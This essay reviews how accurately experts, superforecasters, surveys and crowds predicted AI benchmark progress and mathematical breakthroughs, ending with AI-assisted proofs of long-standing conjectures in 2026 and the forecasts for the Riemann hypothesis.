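In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. His group had made two of the benchmarks. MATH contains problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether a program could recognise pictures altered to fool it, and whether it could tell what was happening in short videos. Professional forecasters on the website Hypermind competed for $5,000 on each question.

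At the time, the best AI solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022 and a little over 50% in June 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the actual score for June 2022 as 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and AI scored about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had thought likely. AI improved somewhat faster than they expected on the videos, but more slowly on the altered pictures.

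The MATH forecast would have missed by much less if its deadline had been one day earlier. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may have hurt their MMLU forecasts. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

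Nobody could have extrapolated a trend on MATH, because the benchmark was only a few months old and researchers had tested very few models on it. But forecasters could have looked at how quickly scores had risen on older benchmarks. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of such cases might still have expected a low score on MATH, but would have given a big jump more than a tiny chance.

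In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. This time they had public evidence that their median of 72.5% was too low, because Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published advances would already give about 74%.

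Steinhardt also checked his reasoning. He had listed several ways the MATH score might rise and expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text, which raises scores further.

### The surveys of AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 machine-learning researchers in mid-2016 when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening, and others gave the chances they saw within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves both involve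 judgement. People who give chances for fixed years tend to imply later dates than people who name the years, and nobody knows which method is more accurate.

The researchers expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, so most of the forecasts are now due. Their forecasts for written tasks were too late. They expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in 2024, but OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021. They expected AI to be able to write a school history essay that would earn a high grade in early 2026, but GPT-4 could do this in early 2023. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90.

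They were too optimistic about physical tasks. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by early 2022, and to assemble any Lego set by late 2024, but no robot could do either by those dates. They were also too optimistic about the mobile game Angry Birds, expecting a program to outplay the best humans by 2019, when humans were still winning the annual contest. They did well on poker, expecting a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker by early 2020. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker.

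In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked a much larger group about the same 32 tasks, as part of a survey of 2,778 researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The expected dates were on average only one year earlier than in a 2022 survey, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. For 11 of the tasks, the expected date was later.

The surveys count a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. The written tasks were therefore feasible before anyone did them, so the forecasts for them were off by more than the completion dates suggest. But some forecasts that look too early, such as the one for Angry Birds, may have failed only because no large laboratory tried.

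### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Each year, school students from about a hundred countries attempt six hard problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and roughly one in twelve wins gold. In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, used the contest to test their disagreement about whether AI would advance in jumps, as Yudkowsky thought, or more smoothly, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Christiano gave at most 8%.

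In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date for this was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

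In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. If Yudkowsky's and Christiano's probabilities reflect their theories, this result was about twice as likely under Yudkowsky's theory as under Christiano's. That makes it fairly weak evidence, since someone who had found the two theories equally plausible should now favour Yudkowsky's by only two to one. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, which neither system solved.

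The result was much easier to foresee by July 2024, when DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. However, they took up to three days on some problems, while students get nine hours for all six.

Participants in the tournament also forecast AI results on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. On average, the experts gave the eventual results a probability of 30%, and the superforecasters gave them 12%. In the first round, superforecasters were 95% sure that AI would not score above 55% on MATH by 2024, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time of that round.

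But across the 38 questions that had come due by 2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters expected direct air capture machines, which remove carbon dioxide from the air, to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

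Neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, or even one that predicts no change. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress for the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI's abilities than most people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. The forecasts were also close on three of the other four benchmarks, but were too low on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 62% and AI reached 82%.

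They did less well outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in cybersecurity, 30% in biological and similar weapons, and 65% in model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier score on these three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

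The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in mid-2025. Every month it asks AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters about AI's future and compares their answers with the general public's. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

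Some of those forecasts have already proved too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored them in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more than most of the panel did. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he had expected 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the top quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on the benchmark's hard problems even by 2030.

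Todd says one of his mistakes was to think in percentage points, so that a rise from 10% to 12% looked as large as one from 2% to 4%. A common way to avoid this is to extrapolate the log-odds of the score p:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later, or from −3.9 to −0.4 in log-odds. Extending that rise of 3.5 a year gives a score of about 90% by the end of September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But in December 2024 OpenAI had announced that its o3 model scored about 24%. Measured from that score, the log-odds rose by only 0.8 in 2025, and the same method gives 55%. As with Kurzweil's chess forecast, the result depends heavily on the starting point.

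The panel's superforecasters have since become more optimistic. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, an AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

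Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, published new forecasts in mid-January 2026. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast for the length of task AI could complete half the time was already clearly too low.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which an AI must work out the rules for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, humans could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% is an increase of at least 5.4 in log-odds over eight months, more than twice FrontierMath's rate in 2025.

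A forecaster in March could have allowed for such a jump based on MATH and LAMBADA, but scores do sometimes stay low. The first test in the ARC series came out in 2019, and five years passed before o3 scored 76% on it.

### Forecasts that were too early

Some well-known forecasts about driverless cars were too optimistic. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully driverless cars in ride services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Neither happened. Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

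Part of the difficulty is that a car must be much more reliable than a benchmark can show. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than that, a company would need them to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of doing so, because exp(−240/80) = exp(−3) ≈ 0.05.

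In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2021. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts his forecast as a miss, along with three forecasts for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Musk that AI would be smarter than any human. By September 2026 the ledger had settled five forecasts, and the only hit was the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal.

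Altman told a conference in May 2026 that his company had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". He had expected AI to eliminate many more entry-level office jobs by then, Thubron reports in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. The Yale Budget Lab had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years has not come due.

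Company revenue is the main exception. Both the AI Digest forecasters and the panel's superforecasters underestimated it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the companies passed $100 billion by July.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months.

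The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The scenario writers estimate that AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as they had predicted for that date. This shortfall matters more than the average because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up research.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explains that he guessed one year at a time, assuming each guess was right when he made the next. He did not expect every detail to come true.

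In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up and his political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological networks, and AI that shifts people's political opinions. Propaganda increased less than he had feared, the internet did not split, and Kokotajlo says he was probably wrong about persuasion.

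Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can predict capabilities by extending steady trends, but have no such trends to extend for politics. Kokotajlo's forecasts don't fit this division perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he correctly predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, but he expected this in mid-2024 and it happened in late 2022. He also expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and that too happened in late 2022.

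### The size and direction of the errors

| Forecast made | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, AI researchers | AI matches the best Putnam entrants in about 2050 | November 2025 | About 24 years too late |
| 2016, AI researchers | High-grade school essay in early 2026 | By early 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| 2016, AI researchers | Robot folds laundry at a shop assistant's speed by early 2022 | Not by then | Too early |
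| 2016, Hinton | AI outperforms radiologists by 2021 | Not by then | Too early |
| 2019, Musk | Over a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 | None from Tesla by then | Too early |
| 2021, Hypermind | Just over 50% on MATH in June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | About 3 years too late |
| 2021, Kokotajlo | AI beats people at Diplomacy in 2025 | Late 2022 | About 3 years too late |
| 2022, superforecasters | Olympiad gold in 2035 | July 2025 | 10 years too late |
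| 2022, experts | Olympiad gold in 2030 | July 2025 | 5 years too late |
| 2022, Steinhardt | MATH score for June 2023 | At his 41st percentile | Close |
| Early 2025, AI Digest survey | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Close |
| Early 2025, AI Digest survey | Revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | About half a year too late |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | Many measures of progress | 65% to 75% of the forecast pace | 4 to 6 months too early per year |
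| August 2025, Todd | 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | More than 3 years too late |
| Spring 2026, expert panel | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May | At least 6 months too late |

In the largest misses, the milestone arrived after 20% to 30% of the time forecasters expected it to take. The Hypermind forecasters expected 50% on MATH after 46 months, and it took 10. The 2016 researchers expected a Putnam win after 34 years, and it took about nine and a half. The superforecasters expected Olympiad gold after about 13 years, and it took three. Dividing every expected wait by four would have roughly corrected these misses, but it would have made the forecasts for laundry, radiologists and cars even worse.

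The AI Digest forecasters and Steinhardt both came close, and both had a recent trend to extend. The AI Digest forecasters were looking only a year ahead, and their survey showed them current scores. Steinhardt had just seen Minerva's result and knew what had produced it. The worst misses were on tasks that AI had not yet attempted or still scored close to zero on.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public lagged furthest behind, AI experts lagged less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too early. He suggests that when company heads said something would happen in six months, a forecast of 6 to 18 months would have done well.

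This is also roughly a ranking by optimism about AI, and optimists did well in this period, so it doesn't prove that company heads have better judgement. They also have an interest in making their products sound imminent. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

### Which forecasts get counted

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) starts with Simon and Newell's chess forecast and includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open. A reader who relied on this collection alone would conclude that AI always arrives later than people say. The AI Forecast Ledger includes successes but covers the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be the boldest.

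Selecting bold forecasts makes forecasters seem to predict events too early, even if they are unbiased as a group. Suppose 100 people predict the date of an event that will happen in 2030, and their guesses average 2030, with a standard deviation of five years. The five earliest guesses will average about ten years too early. If journalists quote only those five, the public will remember the field as overpromising.

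Reviews of recent forecasts have the opposite bias. If someone predicts a milestone for 2040 and it happens in 2026, the error is visible immediately. If it won't happen until 2060, the error isn't visible until 2040 has passed. Todd scored several forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when AI could already have beaten them but could not yet have missed them. The 2016 survey's forecast for the Putnam competition was 24 years too late, but the survey is only ten years old, so an error that large in the other direction could not be visible yet.

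Tournaments reduce both problems by fixing the questions in advance and scoring every participant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording which kinds of forecaster do best. With such short deadlines, forecasts that are too early come due at about the same time as those that are too late.

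### How many independent misses there are

Many of the misses share a cause. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' probabilities for the four AI results were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, these factors would multiply to about 65, strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four results depended on better language models, so anyone who underrated those would have missed all four. The evidence is probably closer to what a single question would provide, or about three to one.

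The same problem affects any average over forecasts. If the errors of n forecasts all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about two.

Still, the misses had more than one cause. In 2022 forecasters underestimated the gains from larger models that wrote out their working. In 2024 and 2025 many underestimated the gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning. Todd says that in early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. In 2026 pretraining also began to improve much faster.

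Counting these as three independent misses is probably fairer than counting them as dozens. If forecasters were equally likely to be too early or too late, all three misses would be in the same direction a quarter of the time. The record therefore gives some reason to move AI forecasts earlier, but much less than it would if every beaten benchmark counted as a separate miss.

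## Mathematical conjectures and the Riemann hypothesis

A famous conjecture is an unusually fair test of whether people can forecast a breakthrough, because mathematicians agree on what would count as success but don't know how to achieve it. A benchmark score can rise gradually and give forecasters a trend to extend, but a conjecture is either settled or not. Forecasters have little to go on except how long similar problems have remained unsolved.

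It used to be less clear when a conjecture had been proved. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Colleagues then found a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed only in September 1994. A computer can now check a very long proof written in Lean within hours. People still have to make sure that the code states the right theorem, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned in a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

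### How long conjectures have lasted

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in New Scientist that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They based their estimate on how long 18 famous problems had taken to solve. Critics objected that a list of solved problems leaves out the ones that have remained unsolved longest.

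Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a larger sample that included open problems. They found dates for 144 conjectures on a Wikipedia list, 60 of which mathematicians had settled by January 2012. In the simplest model that fit the data, an open conjecture has a constant chance of about 1% a year of being settled, which means an average wait of about 100 years and a median of 69.

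Hisano and Sornette seriously doubted this figure. Mathematicians had posed conjectures at a rate that grew by about 2% a year, so much of the sample was young, and a conjecture posed in 1980 could not have lasted more than 32 years by 2012. The list probably also lacked many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades, before they became famous. Other curves fitted about as well, including some in which the hazard changes with age. They concluded that there was too little data, and that the conditions of mathematical work had changed too much, for a meaningful answer.

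They still offered a best guess of 41% for P versus NP by 2024, which looks like a mistake. Their rate gives exactly that over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem:

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41

But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives only about an 11% chance of a solution in the remaining years.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) also starts from Wikipedia, but uses a standard method for samples in which some cases are unfinished. For each year of age, the method reduces the estimated share of conjectures still open by the fraction settled that year. If 50 conjectures are open at age 100 and mathematicians settle one in the next year, it multiplies the share by 49/50. A conjecture that is 80 years old and still open counts in every step up to age 80 and then drops out. The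 resulting half-life is 117 years, which corresponds to about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year. The paper warns that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved and may remember the hardest ones best.

Lindy's law gives nearly the same answer for the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years by 2026, so the rule puts the chance of a proof in the next year at 1/168, or 0.6%.

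Less famous problems are solved faster. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website devoted to Paul Erdős's problems changed the status of 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. That is about 67 a year on a list of roughly a thousand, though in some cases people had only rediscovered or checked an old solution. Using this list as the reference class would have given the Riemann hypothesis a hazard that seemed several times too high at the time but was much closer to what happened.

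### Hilbert's ranking

As the story usually goes, the German mathematician David Hilbert ranked three problems in a 1919 lecture by how close they were to a solution. He reportedly said that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that the youngest people in the hall might live to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that nobody present would live to see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

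The problems were solved in the reverse order. Rodion Kuzmin proved in 1930 that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, and Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider proved the general theorem in 1934 and 1935, while Hilbert was still alive. Fermat's Last Theorem took until 1994 and the Riemann hypothesis until 2026.

The evidence for the story is thin, and Wikipedia's *Hilbert's seventh problem* marks it as needing a citation. Three problems can be solved in only six orders, so even if the story is true, a random ranking would be exactly backwards one time in six. Still, the story shows that a great mathematician's sense of difficulty may be of little use when nobody knows the method.

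### What Riemann proposed

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to nearly all complex numbers s, which have a real and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the values of s at which it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. As Derbyshire (2003) explains in *Hilbert's Eighth Problem*, mathematicians knew by 1900 that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones at negative numbers, have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that the real part of these other zeros is always exactly ½. If so, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the estimate would be off by less than 10²¹.

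### From unit distances to Riemann

At the start of 2026, few people expected AI to settle famous conjectures soon. Scientific American wrote that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that models had not really solved problems that need creativity. On Metaculus' question *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, which covered a list of unsolved research problems, 118 forecasters gave about a 37% chance that AI would have solved two or more by 1 May. AI had solved at most one by then, so these forecasters were not too pessimistic.

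On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he guessed. A week later, according to The Decoder, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

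In July, Levent Alpöge announced that an Anthropic model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra question from 1939 (Fortune, 2026). By the end of the month, other people had announced counterexamples to a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old one, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results. The computation to find them would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices.

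A sceptic could still argue that AI was good at finding counterexamples, which would not help with a hypothesis that nearly everyone thought was true. OpenAI had also tried the Millennium problems and failed, as Understanding AI noted in August. In September OpenAI announced that it had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours checking the result in Lean, according to topontiki.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βρίσκει λύσεις που οι μαθηματικοί αναζητούσαν επί αιώνες* (2026). The 88-hour run amounts to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years.

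OpenAI says it made this effort only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one Millennium problem, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. By that account, the date of the breakthrough depended partly on a rumour about a competitor. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and in November they published a stronger result.

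*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed results on 9.3% of them. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Fewer than half came with a complete check in Lean, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took on average about three hours of the computation available to a paying ChatGPT user. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the sceptic's argument from the summer no longer held.

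One of the papers, 199 pages long and checked in Lean, proved that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Because these zeros are symmetrical about ½, none has a real part below 1/8 either. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a thin region at each edge of the strip with real parts between 0 and 1, and that region narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new result limits the error in estimating the number of primes below 10⁴⁰ to roughly 10³⁵, still far more than the Riemann hypothesis allows. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

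Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could do many new things with them. Alpöge did so within six weeks. His timeline starts with one of OpenAI's 6 October results, on what he calls the Stepanov determinant. Mathematicians had known since the 1940s that a version of the Riemann hypothesis is true for a different kind of number system, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simple proof of it. Alpöge and Claude found a way to adapt Stepanov's argument to ordinary whole numbers.

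The proof's central trick, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very large. Similarly, a whole number that is divisible by a million but smaller than a million can only be zero. Within five days of the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the main argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions.

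Terence Tao's March forecast that a proof would need new ideas seems to have been right, but the date he suggested in October was far too late.

### Masullo's manuscript

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, was close to a proof by a completely different route. Masullo had worked alone for almost 12 years and written a draft of more than 900 pages. He had not used AI, partly because he did not trust AI companies to give him credit.

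Masullo said that his manuscript was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, whereas Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes the remaining gaps as substantive. Derbyshire retells a story about an earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis by a student of Hilbert's, which deeply impressed Hilbert but contained an error that even he could not repair.

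If the draft holds up, the chance of a proof without AI was much higher in 2026 than any base rate implied. If an expert who had read it gave even odds that Masullo would finish within two years, that would be a hazard of about 0.35 a year, roughly 35 times Hisano and Sornette's rate. A few mathematicians had seen the draft months earlier, but Metaculus forecasters had not, so even a careful public forecast would not have accounted for it.

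The two proofs came out on the same day because Alpöge's announcement prompted Vakil's, so the timing is less of a coincidence than it looks. But without that announcement, Masullo might have remained one of the unseen rivals Merton described in his work on simultaneous discovery.

### What forecasters expected

In July 2026, after AI had settled several old conjectures, the median Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s. By 13 November it had moved to about 2035. In mid-October, ten days after OpenAI's release, Tao suggested "maybe 2050", according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, chose June 2035 for a gloomy short story he published in September, in which the Riemann hypothesis is the last Millennium problem to be solved. Revue21's *Maths et IA* describes the story.

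Claude itself did badly. Someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window that covered the last weeks of 2026, and it answered 0.05%, adding that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Over a year, 0.05% in 40 days amounts to

0.0005 × 365/40 ≈ 0.0046

or about 0.5%, close to the old base rate for famous conjectures. The Metaculus crowd's median of 2035 implies nearly 0.9% for the same 40 days, which Claude's answer had ruled out as too high. It also ignored a useful clue. People rarely ask about such a short window for a 167-year-old problem unless something has happened.

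Very few people predicted a proof in 2026. On 21 December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. This was a good bet for Schwartz only if the chance of a proof within two years was above 50%, which means a hazard of at least 0.34 a year. Litt lost, but his bet was sensible, because even at the 8% a year that the crowd reached two years later, he had about an 85% chance of winning and an expected gain of about $140.

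The most accurate date came from a joke that a social media user called Myk posted on 20 July. In this mock history of the near future, the Riemann hypothesis was proved on 21 November 2026, one day after the real announcement. The proof also fit in a tweet, and a few months later someone overturned Gödel's theorem. If a thousand people each picked a random day in the next ten years, there would be a 56% chance that at least one landed within a day of the right date.

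The table converts the forecasts into hazards, treating each one as constant and Tao's date as a median.

| Forecast | When made | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette, famous conjectures in general | 2012 | 0.01 |
| AI Impacts, famous conjectures in general | 2020 | 0.006 |
| Matt Schwartz, proof by the end of 2026 at even odds | December 2024 | At least 0.34 |
| Metaculus, median December 2059 | November 2025 | 0.02 |
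| Metaculus, median in the 2040s | July 2026 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Tao, "maybe 2050" | October 2026 | 0.03 |
| Metaculus, median about 2035 | November 2026 | 0.08 |
| Claude, 0.05% in 40 days | November 2026 | 0.005 |

The crowd's forecast was moving in the right direction, and its hazard rate for a proof quadrupled in a year. But it still gave only about a 1% chance of a proof in the last seven weeks of 2026.

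### How much the hazard changed

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. People had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025 combined, and never more than four in a year.

If all 100 were open at the start of those six months, the hazard h for an average problem follows from

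1 − exp(−h/2) = 0.32

h = −2 × ln(0.68) ≈ 0.77 a year

At that rate, an average problem on the list has about a 54% chance of being resolved within a year, but this estimate depends on how many problems were open. If the list also includes problems resolved between 1992 and 2025, as few as 69 were still open in spring 2026, and the hazard was about 1.25.

On that second reading, all 100 were open in 1992 and mathematicians resolved at most 31 in 34 years, which gives a hazard of no more than 0.011 a year. This is close to the 0.01 that Hisano and Sornette estimated from a different list. So the old base rate described mathematics well until about May 2026, when the hazard rose roughly seventyfold or more.

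Measuring a hazard in calendar years assumes that people keep working at about the same pace. Hisano and Sornette allowed for the number of mathematicians to grow by about 2% a year, which was reasonable for the past two centuries. OpenAI's agents did a combined century of work on Navier–Stokes in less than four days. The extra hours would not have helped if the models had been too weak to use them, so better models and more computation probably both mattered. The counts can't separate their effects.

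The rate of 0.77 may not last. If 40 of the 100 problems were within reach of the 2026 models and AI resolved 32 of them in six months, only eight would remain within reach. The same models would then resolve about six of the remaining 68 problems in the next six months, or 9% instead of 32%. Better models would bring more problems within reach and push the rate back up.

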